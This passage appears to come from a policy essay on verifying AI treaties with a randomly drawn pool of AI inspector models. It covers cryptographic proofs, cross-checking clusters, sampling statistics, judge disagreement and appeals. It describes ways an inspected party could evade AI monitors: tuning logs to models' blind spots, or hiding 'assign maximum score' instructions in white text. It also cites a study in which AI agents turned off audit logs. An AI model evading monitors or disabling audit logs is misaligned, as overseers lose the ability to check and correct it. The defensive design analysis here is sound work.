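A *zero-knowledge proof* offers much stronger protection. It lets Y verify that C produced this verdict from the records X committed to, without seeing the records. X could produce the proof on its own machines, so Y would need no equipment inside X's data centre. But producing the proof takes an enormous amount of calculation. Anchuri and colleagues timed one such system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single pass through Llama-2-7B. Their own method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, about 67,000 times faster.

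| Method | Extra work for each check | What Y still has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | One signature by the chip | The chip's maker, its supply chain and the secrecy of its signing key |
| Running C again | Roughly one more run | Y's own machine, and a good way of handling rounding |
| Sampled proof, 7-billion-weight model | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 3.4 MB of proof | Nobody being able to forge values that fit C's weights |
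| Zero-knowledge proof, 7-billion-weight model | 388 seconds, 0.18 MB of proof | The cryptography, and a whole-number version of C that behaves like the original |

The last row includes a whole-number version because zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. A proof may therefore be for a slightly different calculation from the one the chip ran. According to Cankaya, reproducing a chip's rounding exactly inside such a proof is an open problem.

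For X and Y, running C again looks like the best choice today. They hold few inspections, so they can handle twice the computing for each one, and they already need a sealed environment for the first run. Zero-knowledge proofs would become more attractive if they became efficient enough to replace that environment.

### Three machines that check one another

If Y's machine does the second run, X will worry that the machine might leak secrets. Cankaya's design addresses this with at least three small computer clusters in an isolated part of X's data centre. X trusts one, Y trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Optical splitters, which are simple pieces of glass, send the same input to all three. No verdict leaves until the clusters agree, and X sees an exact copy of whatever goes to Y.

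A cheat would have to corrupt all three clusters in the same way at the same time. That is hard only if the clusters don't share a weakness, so they need different chips, suppliers and software. Shared blind spots can undermine the pool of inspectors in the same way.

C needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya would put each group of fast chips under a small, simple controller that its own side has built. The controller sends the chips the model and the records but not the expected result, which a corrupt chip could simply return. Without that result, a chip can match it only by doing the calculation.

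When two clusters disagree, a referee can also find out which is wrong without repeating the whole run. Anchuri and colleagues describe a method for two machines that works if at least one is honest. The machines compare their values halfway through the calculation. If the values match, the error must come later; otherwise, it must come earlier. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so a calculation of a million steps needs only about 20 comparisons. The referee then recomputes just the first step where their results differ. The machines have to round numbers identically, or two honest ones could disagree.

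### Lessons from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have long worried about equipment that the other side has had access to. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), they put tamper-indicating seals on cameras, authenticate the data, and test detectors on materials with known properties. Under START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the inspected side supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and could examine the rest. The inspectors could then test the equipment for sabotage. X and Y could similarly test each cluster by giving it a few records with known answers before every inspection.

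They would also need to agree in advance on who may test what. In 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain staged an exercise in which one team played a country dismantling its warheads and another played the foreign monitors. According to a later review quoted in FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors didn't expect to have to explain why they wanted to test or reject equipment, while the hosts expected an equal say. This caused confusion and friction, even though the two countries were close allies.

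Random selection can also help protect equipment. *Verifying the Authenticity of Nuclear Warheads Without Revealing Sensitive Design Information* discusses picking warheads at random where a country has deployed them. If the inspectors take only a small share of the stock, the country can't reliably fool them without deploying large numbers of fakes.

X and Y could apply this reasoning to their machines. Suppose X builds ten identical controllers for a shared part of the system, and the two states use the beacon to pick one for the inspection and others for Y to dismantle. If Y dismantles only one, X does best to rig five of the ten, which gives it a 28% chance that a rigged controller runs the inspection and Y dismantles a clean one.

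Dismantling three spares would cut X's best chance to 13%. Dismantling all nine would only cut it to 10%, because X could rig a single machine and hope that the draw picks it. To lower it further, the states would need to build more than ten machines. The machine that runs the inspection can't go to Y's laboratory afterwards, because it has held X's secrets.

This works only if taking a machine apart reveals the tampering. Cankaya cites research in which engineers sabotaged a chip by changing how they treated the silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. X and Y should therefore use this method only for the simplest parts, such as controllers and optical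 splitters, and rely on comparing several clusters for the rest.

### Sealing the input and the verdict

The last item on the trail is a signed record that contains hashes of everything C read, its working notes and its verdict. If X had given C a doctored log, the log's hash wouldn't match the one X handed over before the draw. If Y later claimed that C had found a breach, X could produce the verdict and show that it matches the hash Y signed. Both states should sign the verdict's hash before either learns the verdict, so that neither can refuse to sign because it dislikes the result.

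But X could have falsified the log before hashing it. Cankaya's design therefore uses devices called *network taps*, which sit on the cables leading out of X's AI servers. They hash all the traffic and send the hashes to both states, while the traffic itself stays with X. X recalculates the hashes to check that the taps aren't leaking anything else. Y now has hashes of what X's machines sent and received, so X can't simply make up a harmless record later. X could still try to send data by another route, such as radio signals or the power lines, so the design also includes guards, sensors and shielding.

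Y can then challenge a random sample of the hashes. X supplies the matching data, and the three clusters rerun the job that X says produced it. An inspector model reads the job only after these checks. There are three ways for the process to fail:

- X can't supply data that matches a hash. X has failed the challenge outright.
- The rerun doesn't reproduce the traffic. X may have lied about the job or its settings, or there may have been a technical fault, so the states investigate.
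- The clusters disagree with one another. The environment releases no finding, and the states investigate.

### What 3,000 clean checks show

If a fraction p of the jobs are flawed, a random sample of n jobs includes at least one flawed job with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 95%. So if Y checks 3,000 jobs and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one job in a thousand is flawed.

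| Clean checks | Highest share of flawed jobs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Checking a huge data centre takes about as much computation as checking a small one, so even zero-knowledge proofs are worth considering. Cankaya uses a figure of 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would occupy 28 of the example fleet's 200,000 chips for a day. A model 100 times as large might need ten times as many chips, if proving time keeps growing as slowly as it has for smaller models.

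But a tenth of a percent of the example fleet's roughly 17 billion daily requests is about 17 million, and that many could break the rules without the sample revealing it. If the jobs are all about the same size, that is roughly the work of 200 chips. A very large training run would need far more, but a few thousand requests for help with a banned weapon would easily fit within the 17 million. Random sampling is therefore much better at enforcing limits on the amount of computing than at enforcing bans on rare, dangerous uses.

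The calculation also assumes that each check detects any flaw present. If checks miss 10% of flaws at random, Y needs about 3,300 clean checks instead of 3,000. More checks by the same inspector don't help against tuning. A perfect trail proves that C read the right records and reached this verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

### When an honest check fails

The same formula also gives the chance of a false alarm when X is honest. If one rerun in a thousand wrongly reports a mismatch, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so Y would see an apparent violation after almost every audit.

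Lin and Zhang reach a related result for their computing market, in which a worker loses all pending pay if an audit finds cheating. Auditing more often deters cheats but also punishes more honest workers by mistake. In their model, no audit rate can deter cheats and keep honest workers in the market unless the ratio of false alarms to correct detections is low enough. If honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income and an audit catches 90% of cheats, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.9%.

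Cankaya notes that cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a chip's memory could all produce the same failed check. X has little to fear from inspection if it can always blame a fault, but the agreement won't last long if Y treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya wants the states to study typical false alarms before they start, and to agree on steps for determining whether a failed check came from technical error or deliberate cheating.

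X and Y could first rerun the failed job on all three clusters. If a flipped bit caused the mismatch, the second run should match, because the error is unlikely to happen again in the same place. If the mismatch returns, they could try a spare machine and then the exact type of chip that X says it used. A software bug would probably affect other jobs with the same settings, including harmless ones that Y could run as a test. If the test jobs all pass and only the suspicious job keeps failing, X will have a hard time blaming the equipment.

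## What if different inspectors judge the same conduct differently?

Even if both states can prove that model C ran correctly, X may have been lucky or unlucky to draw C. Rotation works because the models miss different violations. But such models will usually also make different false accusations, so the verdict on an honest party depends partly on the draw.

The earlier calculations gave every model a false-alarm rate of 3%. Suppose instead that A and B wrongly flag 1% of clean records, C 2%, D 3% and E 8%. The average is still 3%, but E is eight times as likely as A to wrongly flag an honest X. Over 50 inspections, with a random draw each time, X has about a 78% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). The chance would be 39% if A carried out every inspection and 98% if E did.

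These figures assume that false alarms are independent from one inspection to the next, but a model that misreads the way X labels its test runs may misread it every time. In the extreme case, where each model always gives the same party the same verdict, about 86% of honest parties would never face a false alarm. The other 14% would face all the false alarms, one each time they drew a model that misreads their conduct. The average would still be 1.5 false alarms in 50 inspections.

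The states could drop E, which causes more than half of the false alarms. X's chance of at least one false alarm in 50 inspections would fall from 78% to 59%. But E may be the only model that catches some kinds of violation. If X commits one of these, dropping E cuts the chance of catching it from 18% to zero. A guilty X can also use E's false alarms to argue for its removal.

### Judges drawn by lot

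American immigration courts assign nearly all asylum cases to their judges at random. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed about 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges over four and a half years. Because of the random assignment, judges in the same building who each hear hundreds of cases from one country should see a similar mix of strong and weak claims. Their grant rates should therefore be similar too, but some were very far apart:

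| Court and applicants | One judge granted | Another judge granted |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |

The two Miami judges decided 426 and 334 Colombian cases, far too many for chance to explain the gap. If both had decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83.

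Asylum officers, who decide many claims before they reach a court, also receive their cases at random, and some of their offices were much more consistent than others. In one region, only 3 of 42 officers had a grant rate for Chinese applicants more than 50% above or below the regional average. In another, 31 of 52 did, including one who refused all 273 of their Chinese applicants. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues think that training and supervision could explain why some offices were more consistent.

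They don't claim to know which judges were right. A judge who grants 5% of claims may be too harsh, or one who grants 88% may be too generous. The decisions date from the early 2000s, but CGRS's *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) cites newer research that found the disparities persisted. X and Y can learn more about their inspectors than we can learn about judges from these figures, because they can give all five models the same records, including some with planted violations.

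### How often AI judges disagree

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, did much the same with company documents. They gave seven models from different developers the transcripts of 1,946 calls in which managers answered analysts' questions. With identical instructions, each model scored every transcript on 13 measures, such as how positive the managers sounded and how clearly they answered. Boustanifar and Mansouri then divided the variation in the scores into three parts:

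- 34.4% came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on.
- 33.4% came from some models giving higher scores than others throughout.
- 32.2% came from models reacting differently to particular transcripts.

If inspectors behave similarly, X and Y can correct for an always-strict model by raising its threshold. That won't help when two equally strict models flag different records.

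More precise instructions did not solve the problem. The models agreed most about whether the managers sounded positive, where shared differences between transcripts explained 74% of the variation. They agreed least when the instructions specified exactly which kinds of words to count (4%), perhaps partly because language models are often poor at counting. The main test used inexpensive models available in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but still substantially.

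The judge's influence also varies with the task. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variation in scores for summaries to the choice of judge, but only 0.6% for translations. Having judges read more material doesn't necessarily reduce their differences, because a consistently generous judge will score the extra material generously too. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), such constant differences between judges account for over 94% of the variance in overall scores on one benchmark.

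A single model can also disagree with itself. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score the same answers repeatedly, and 44.7% of the variation came from the same model changing its score for the same answer. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of AI for the German public sector, scores from different judges varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. X and Y can make C's verdict repeatable by fixing its seed before the inspection, but that seed could still happen to produce a verdict that most other seeds would not.

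In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) studied pass-or-fail verdicts, which are closer to an inspector's. AI umpires rated the difficulty of 378 actions in a simulated crisis, and a die roll then decided whether each action succeeded. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and ran the same umpire again. When the umpire could only adjust a difficulty number from the rulebook, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed. When it set the number freely, 14% to 16% changed. Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share of outcomes that changed by only about 3 percentage points compared with rerunning the same model, and nine games were too few to confirm that difference.

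In Epstein's preprint, a panel of four AI umpires reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. X and Y would similarly miss a lot of disagreement if they compared only how often each model raises a flag. The preprint measures how stable the rulings are and does not test whether they are right.

Inspectors sometimes disagree because the rule is unclear. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes Thai bar-exam answers for which human examiners and AI judges agreed on the missing legal citation. The marking rules didn't specify how to mark such an answer, so one examiner marked strictly, two generously, and three AI judges gave marks in between. X and Y could run all five models on borderline records before the treaty takes effect, and clarify the rule wherever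 the models disagree. Unlike most remedies, this would not make real violations harder to catch.

### Is an unlucky draw unfair?

A random draw treats X and Y equally in one sense. Both face the same five models with the same odds, and neither can assign the strictest model to its rival. People often accept a lottery as fair when there is no better way to divide a benefit or burden.

But an equal chance beforehand is little comfort to the Colombian applicant who draws the judge with the 5% grant rate. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues object that a "spin of the wheel of chance" can decide whether someone is sent back to danger. They argue that similar cases should have similar outcomes, and that those outcomes should depend on the law rather than on the leanings of whichever official gets the file. They also value predictability, because people who can foresee a ruling can often settle a dispute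 without one.

X needs predictability as well. Suppose it wants to run an experiment close to the treaty's limit, and C would allow it but E would not. X must either give up research that the treaty may permit or risk an accusation. The states could let X ask for a ruling in advance, which would bind whichever model they later draw. X would then know how the rule applies before it learns which model will inspect it. A dishonest X could use such requests to explore the limits of the rule, but it can do that anyway if it holds copies of all five models.

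Some philosophers who write about hiring and lending software see less wrong with arbitrary decisions. An employer whose poor screening program rejects good applicants hurts its own business, but it has no duty to applicants to run that business well. On this view, a single arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody unless it breaks some other duty, such as a ban on racial discrimination or a promise to use announced criteria.

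A greater worry is that many employers will use the same program. Every program makes some mistakes, and if one wrongly rejects a person, it will do so at every company that uses it. Different programs may also make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data. The proposed remedy is to keep several programs that are about equally good and pick one at random for each decision. If one program wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, each may still be accepted when the other program is picked.

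This is a good argument for rotating inspectors, particularly if many states or companies would otherwise face the same one. But the defence of arbitrary decisions doesn't apply to a treaty, because X and Y have promised each other to apply agreed rules. X also needs a clean verdict every time, whereas a job applicant like Alice needs only one employer to say yes.

Suppose exactly one of the five models always misreads X's honest records. If the states draw one model and keep it for ten inspections, X has a 20% chance of ten false accusations and an 80% chance of none. Rotation makes ten false accusations less likely, but it raises the chance of at least one from 20% to 89%. Under rotation, X would face two false accusations on average.

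X can at least defend itself better under rotation. If E flags a practice that A, B, C and D have all passed, X can argue that E is mistaken. But X would make the same argument if it were guilty and only E could detect the violation.

### The same false-alarm rate for every model

The states can calibrate the models so that the outcome depends less on which one is drawn. If each model gives records a suspicion score, the states can raise E's threshold until it flags 3% of clean test records, and lower the thresholds of A, B and C until they also flag 3%. An honest X then faces the same risk of being wrongly flagged whichever model it draws.

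This weakens deterrence only slightly if the models are good at telling clean records from violations. Suppose that each model caught 90% of violations outside its blind spot at its old threshold, and that its scores for clean records and for violations follow bell curves of equal width. At the new thresholds, E would catch about 79% and A and B about 96%. The chance of catching an X tuned only to A would fall from 0.72 to about 0.71, and the chance of catching conduct that only E can detect would fall from 0.18 to about 0.16.

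The states could go further and set every model's false alarm rate to 1% per inspection. That would cut X's chance of a false alarm over 50 inspections from 78% to 39%, while an X tuned to A would still face a detection chance of about 0.64.

Calibration doesn't make the models flag the same records, though. Five models could each flag 3% of clean records with no overlap. The states also can't assume that the thresholds will work outside the test.

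In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) had AI models watch groups of AI agents and warn of rule violations, such as an agent turning off an audit log, before they happened. The thresholds for giving a warning came from episodes in which the agents had no special reason to break the rules. With the same thresholds, in episodes with incentives or pressure, GPT-6 Astra warned of only 1% of the violations and Gemini 4 Argon warned of 66%. Predicting a violation is harder than finding one in the records, and monitors that saw the agent's action almost never raised a false alarm. Still, X and Y should test how many violations each model catches after calibration, using records from a party that is trying to cheat.

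The states should calibrate how often inspectors flag violations using only test records whose true answers the states know, and should not set a quota for verdicts in real inspections. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues reject quotas for asylum judges, partly because nobody knows the right grant rate and partly because conditions in the applicants' countries change. A rule that every inspector must flag 3% of real inspections would have the same faults. It would force inspectors to accuse honest parties when fewer than 3% of inspections involve violations, and to ignore violations when more do.

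### Asking a second model

The states could also require a second model, drawn from the other four, to check any flag the first one raises, and make an accusation only if both models flag the records. With the original unequal rates, and if the two models' mistakes are independent, this lowers the false-alarm rate from 3% to about 0.07%. Over 50 inspections, X's chance of a false accusation drops from 78% to about 4%.

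Confirmation also lets more violations through. Suppose X's conduct passes A and B, while C, D and E each have a 90% chance of catching it. The chance that both draws pick from those three is 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, and the chance that both models then flag the conduct is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. X is therefore caught with probability 0.3 × 0.81, or about 0.24, compared with 0.54 without confirmation.

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, that chance is barely enough to deter X. If X's conduct also passes C, the chance falls to 0.08, and the penalty would have to rise above 11 to deter X. If only one model can catch the conduct, no penalty is enough, because nothing can confirm that model's flag.

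The benefit to honest parties may also be smaller than it looks, since models often share mistakes. If the second model repeated half of the first one's false alarms, X would still have a 53% chance of a false accusation over 50 inspections. In that case, calibrating every model to a 1% false-alarm rate would protect X better and let fewer violations through.

### Appeals to the pool or to people

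Instead of getting a second draw, X could be allowed to appeal to the full pool of five models, and the flag would stand only if at least three agreed. Adding judges can change a verdict. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses three AI judges, the verdict of any two matched that of all three on only 78% to 89% of the statements they checked. But a guilty X would always appeal, and a majority rule would clear any conduct that three of the models pass.

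People whom both states trust could hear the appeal instead. The table compares these options, assuming that the reviewers uphold 90% of correct flags and 10% of false ones, and that all mistakes are independent:

| | First flag stands | Second model must agree | Three of five on appeal | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches conduct that passes no model | 90% | 81% | 90% | 81% |
| Catches conduct that passes 1 model | 72% | 49% | 70% | 65% |
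| Catches conduct that passes 2 models | 54% | 24% | 44% | 49% |
| Catches conduct that passes 3 models | 36% | 8% | 0% | 32% |
| Catches conduct that passes 4 models | 18% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| At least one false accusation in 50 inspections | 78% | 4% | under 1% | 14% |

Human review keeps most of the deterrent because the reviewers don't have to find the violation. The inspector can name the rule and the record, so the reviewers only have to decide whether the accusation is right. This would help even when two models disagree about the rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that when two models applying the same moderation policy reached different decisions, they tended to cite different parts of it.

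Human review reduces X's confidentiality somewhat, though people would read an honest X's records in only about one or two of every 50 inspections. Sending people only the doubtful flags would reduce their access further, but a model's own confidence is a poor guide to which flags are doubtful. Boustanifar and Mansouri's models agreed no more often when they reported high confidence. None of Epstein's four panel members reported being unsure in 1,511 rulings, and the spread of their estimates didn't show which rulings were fragile. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) did find, however, that a moderation model's confidence was the best signal of which automatic decisions were risky enough to send to a person, though it barely tracked disagreement among people. With so few flags, X and Y can have people review all of them.

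Human reviewers will disagree too. When people in the moderation study chose which of the two models had decided better, their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. An appeal body's decisions can also shift without any change in its rules. The American board that hears asylum appeals decided 37% of them in the applicant's favour in the 2001 fiscal year and 13% a year later. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that the Attorney General had meanwhile removed several members and let single members decide most cases, often in a few lines. They can't say which rate was fairer, but they suspect that the board had stopped working as an effective check. X and Y should therefore fix the number of reviewers and how they are chosen, and require written reasons for every decision.

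If only X can appeal, appeals can only remove flags, so every successful appeal by a guilty X weakens deterrence. The states can offset this by having the reviewers also re-examine one in ten clean verdicts, as in the earlier example. That would raise the chance of catching conduct that passes four of the five models from 0.16 to about 0.24, which is enough to deter X.

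## How much of the lost transparency comes back?

X can appeal against a flag, but to argue well it has to know how the flag came about. A secret inspector takes that knowledge away, and rotation gives some of it back. How much depends on what X wants to know, and a party under inspection may ask six different things:

1. What are the rules?
2. Which models may judge me?
3. How did I get this one?
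4. Did it really run?
5. Why did it reach its verdict?
6. Could I have foreseen that verdict?

The table compares four arrangements. With a secret model, Y picks the model and refuses to disclose it, as the Dutch government did with SyRI's risk model. In the other three, both states sign the models' fingerprints beforehand and can check each inspection afterwards. If the pool is open, both states hold copies of its models, but sealed models run only inside the sealed environment.

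| | One known model | One secret model | Open rotating pool | Sealed rotating pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What are the rules? | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Which models may judge me? | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| How did I get this one? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it really run? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why this verdict? | Clues only | No | Clues only | No |
| Could I have foreseen it? | Yes | No | Partly | Hardly |

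The rules include the treaty and a model's instructions for applying it. The states can publish the instructions even if they seal the models, so X can read both in three of the four arrangements. Under the fourth, the secret model, X can read the treaty but not the instructions.

X has its own copy of a known model and of every model in an open pool. It knows the fingerprints and test scores of the five models in a sealed pool, but it can't examine the models themselves. It has no information about a secret model.

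X knows how a known model was chosen because it agreed to that model by name. With either kind of pool, X can recompute the draw, since the formula needs only a list of fingerprints in a fixed order. Hashes and reruns can then show that the right model ran, even if X has never seen inside it. With a secret model, X has only Y's word for how the model was chosen and whether the right one ran. A known model would also score "no" here if the states skipped the hashes and reruns.

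None of the arrangements supplies reasons for a verdict. If X has a copy of C, it can remove one record at a time until the flag disappears, but this shows only which record mattered, not why. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) gives three explanations for a program that treats two inputs very differently. Somebody may have written a special case for one of them, the two may belong in different categories, or the rule may overreact to small changes. X would want to know which explanation applies, but outside testing often can't determine that. The states could make C write out its reasons under any of the arrangements, but the hashes would prove only that C wrote them, not that they explain the verdict.

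X can predict a known model's verdict by running that model on X's records. If the pool is open, X can run all five models. If four clear the records and E flags them, X has a 20% chance of being flagged at each inspection. With a sealed pool, X knows only averages, such as that C flags 3% of clean test records.

The lost transparency can't all come back, because an honest X that rehearses to avoid a misunderstanding does exactly the same thing with its copies of the models as a guilty X that tunes its records.

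### Open or sealed?

An open pool lets X study all five models together and look for a violation that they all miss. Sealing the pool makes that search much slower, but it also puts honest parties at a disadvantage. Suppose E misreads the way X labels its test runs. With an open pool, X can discover this before any inspection and either change its labels or complain, whereas with a sealed pool it first learns of the problem when E accuses it.

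A sealed pool is still better than SyRI, because X can check the draw and knows that Y faces the same list. But X has to trust whoever tested the models, and it can't look for a hidden trigger itself.

Which kind of pool is better depends on the agreement. If one hidden training run could give X a decisive lead, Y will probably insist on sealed models and rely on human review to correct false alarms. A regulator that inspects hundreds of companies for minor breaches might prefer an open pool, because most of the companies are honest and benefit from being able to check themselves.

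### Publishing models when they retire

The states could keep each model sealed while it is in the pool and release it afterward. X could then run the retired model on its old records, compare the result with the signed verdict, and search for triggers and systematic mistakes.

The delay depends on how often the states replace models. If they replace one of the five every three months, X would wait 7.5 months on average after an inspection, and at most 15 months. That is soon enough to correct the record but perhaps too late to undo sanctions.

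Delayed release also lets X practise on retired models. Suppose X tunes its records to one whose misses have a correlation of 0.39 with those of the current five, the highest figure Kohli found on his language tasks. X's chance of being caught is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.39), or about 0.55. If the model were still in the pool, the chance would be 0.44. Both are well above the 0.2 needed to deter X. But after several years X would have a dozen retired models, and conduct that passes all of them is more likely to pass the current pool.

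The signed fingerprint of the pool makes this arrangement enforceable, because both states would notice if anyone released an altered version of C. A supplier could still claim to have lost the file. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same weakness in cryptographic commitments and suggest that an oversight body could punish a refusal to disclose and assume the worst about the missing contents. Here, the states could repeat every inspection C carried out.

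Some models may never be safe to publish. Harack points out that a test of what an AI knows about biological weapons may itself have to contain such knowledge. An inspector trained to recognise weapons research would have the same problem, even after it was retired.

### Trusted reviewers and test scores

If the states can't release a model, they can let a few trusted people examine it. Courts already work this way. Kroll and colleagues note that American courts limit disclosure of classified information and seal juvenile records, and conclude that good oversight doesn't always need full information.

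But a reviewer who can test the pool properly can also learn how to evade it. Checking for false alarms on clean records reveals little about what a model misses, but a reviewer who also tries disguised violations may find one that gets past all five models, and will still know it after leaving. The sealed environment could therefore run the reviewers' tests and return only totals.

The states could also publish test scores without any reviewer. They should not publish the misses in detail, because a list of the planted violations that every model overlooked would show others how to cheat. False alarms are safer to publish. If the states publish which clean records E wrongly flagged, an honest X can see that its own labels will cause trouble. A guilty X would learn a little about how to look innocent, but much less than it would learn from the misses. A reasonable compromise is to publish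 the false alarms in full and only the total number of misses for each model.

### A hidden judge for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to check a single secret model. In its setting, a public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency hides the model and its scoring guide because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of proposing better science. Applicants and auditors still need evidence that the agency used the model it had approved.

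When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes of the model, the scoring guide, the instructions and the software, and puts the list in a public log. It then handles each proposal in four steps:

- It hashes the file exactly as the applicant submitted it.
- It reduces the file to its visible text and hashes that version too.
- The model scores the text inside a sealed environment, where the chip attests to what it loaded.
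- The environment signs a time-stamped bundle that links both hashes, the model, the scoring guide and the output.

An appeal board can compare the bundle with the public list. A human panel, not the model, decides who gets the money.

The agency removes hidden text because an applicant might write "assign maximum score" in white letters on a white page. The software records anything suspicious it finds, so an auditor can see what it removed. X could try the same trick by hiding instructions in its logs, so an inspection treaty would need a similar cleaning step. Bicakci warns that no cleaning program can anticipate every hiding place.

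On the six questions, this scheme does better than an ordinary secret model. The biggest gain is that an auditor can now check whether the approved model ran, and the design shows that this proof doesn't depend on rotation. The agency also has to commit publicly to its choice of model, although applicants don't learn how it chose. The output includes written justifications, which give X more than "no breach found" would, but they aren't guaranteed to explain the score. Applicants still can't read the full scoring guide, identify the model or predict their result.

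Bicakci acknowledges that the proof would not reveal a biased model with a poor scoring guide if the agency used it consistently. The agency would also have a conflict of interest if it kept the list of approved hashes itself, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it. The paper describes a design but reports no trial, and Bicakci leaves others to measure how much extra computing it would need.

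The public list could also reveal the secret. Bicakci allows the agency to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the list contains a plain hash of that model, applicants can hash the popular open models and look for a match. The agency could prevent this by adding a salt, as in the commit-reveal draw, but the paper doesn't mention one.

Even if the model's name stays secret, applicants can gradually infer from the winners which proposals it scores highly, as Bicakci acknowledges. With one fixed model, what they learn stays useful in every round. Rotating models would help, but a separate draw for each proposal would be unfair because applicants compete for the same money and some would get a more lenient model. The agency could instead draw one model for the whole round after the submission deadline and publish its name once the appeals are over. It would then have to replace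 that model in the pool, or applicants would have a one-in-five chance of being judged by a model they had already studied.

### Is a fair procedure enough?

Kroll and colleagues argue that authorities can show a decision followed the rules without disclosing everything behind it. They also think full disclosure would leave an important doubt. A traveller whom airport staff pull aside for a search could read the published rule and still not know whether they followed it or picked her on a whim.

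The alternative, *procedural regularity*, has four parts. The authority applies the same policy to every case, and it records that policy before it knows whom the policy will affect. Others can reproduce each decision from the policy and the inputs. If the decision involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result controls the random numbers.

The five-model pool easily meets the last two conditions because of the beacon, the fixed seeds and the reruns. It applies the same policy to every case only if "draw one of these five at equal odds" counts as the policy. By that standard, the Miami immigration court was regular too, even though its judges had very different grant rates. Kroll and colleagues say that a regular procedure can still be a bad one.

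Recording the policy early is less useful to X and Y than to a tax office. Kroll and colleagues want to prevent officials from shaping a rule to hurt a particular person, for example by giving extra weight to taxpayers with a certain postcode, sex and birth month. X and Y know from the start that the models will judge only them, so Y could nominate a model that becomes stricter whenever it sees X's date format, and locking the pool would preserve that bias. Converting both states' records to a common format would remove the most obvious clues, though X's writing style or software might still identify it.

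Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that seeing inside a system is enough to make anyone accountable for it. The pool partly supports that doubt, because if X opened C's files, it would find billions of numbers and no readable rule. Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that a machine-learning system's source code shows how the system learns but not what it has learned. X learns more from running C than from looking at its files, though a small state with few engineers or chips might learn little from either.

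If X proves that C misread its records, Y can still ignore the proof unless the treaty gives somebody the power to overturn the verdict. With an open pool but no appeal, X could therefore know exactly why the verdict was wrong and have no way to correct it.

### How much secrecy does the fear of gaming justify?

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that disclosure lets people game decisions less often than officials and companies usually claim. In their view, people can game a decision only if it relies on a loose proxy, one they can change without changing what it stands for. Changing the proxy must also be worth the effort, and people must know enough about how the system combines its inputs to change the right ones together.

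In one of their examples, the police look for drug couriers who buy plane tickets at the last minute with cash. A smuggler who learned this could book two weeks ahead by card, but that might be impractical for the business and would leave a data trail. A treaty inspector could use proxies that are similarly hard to fake. Knowing exactly how an electricity meter works wouldn't let X run a huge training job without using power, so the states can publish such checks in full.

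X's written logs are much easier to change. Cofone and Strandburg consider false reporting a limited threat because decision makers can often get their data from third parties, but X writes most of its logs itself. They also expect complex models to be hard to game, since people would have to understand how the many inputs interact. That is reassuring if X has only a description of the models, but if it has copies, it can tune its logs by trial and error without understanding the models.

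Their argument therefore justifies sealing the models but little else. They observe that banks and credit bureaus tell customers which factors count without revealing the exact weight of each. X and Y could similarly disclose the inspectors' instructions, the odds of the draw, the total error rates and the sources of the training data. If all of C's examples of violations came from Y's intelligence service, X would have good reason to ask for a different model.

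Cofone and Strandburg also point out that people who change their behaviour in response to disclosure aren't always cheating. Someone who starts paying on time after learning that lenders value prompt payment becomes a better borrower. If X learns that the inspectors often misread unlabelled test runs and begins to label them honestly, both states benefit.

They warn that decision makers have their own reasons for secrecy. A system built on weak proxies is easy to game, so its owner can cite the risk of gaming as an excuse to hide how weak the system is. A supplier of a poor inspector model could make the same excuse to X and Y. The states could settle such claims by experiment. Suppose a test team gets 4 of 100 disguised training runs past the pool without the instructions and 5 of 100 with them. The instructions have barely helped, so there is no good reason to hide them. There would be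 a good reason if the team got 40 past the pool with the instructions.

### Which gaming should the states try to stop?

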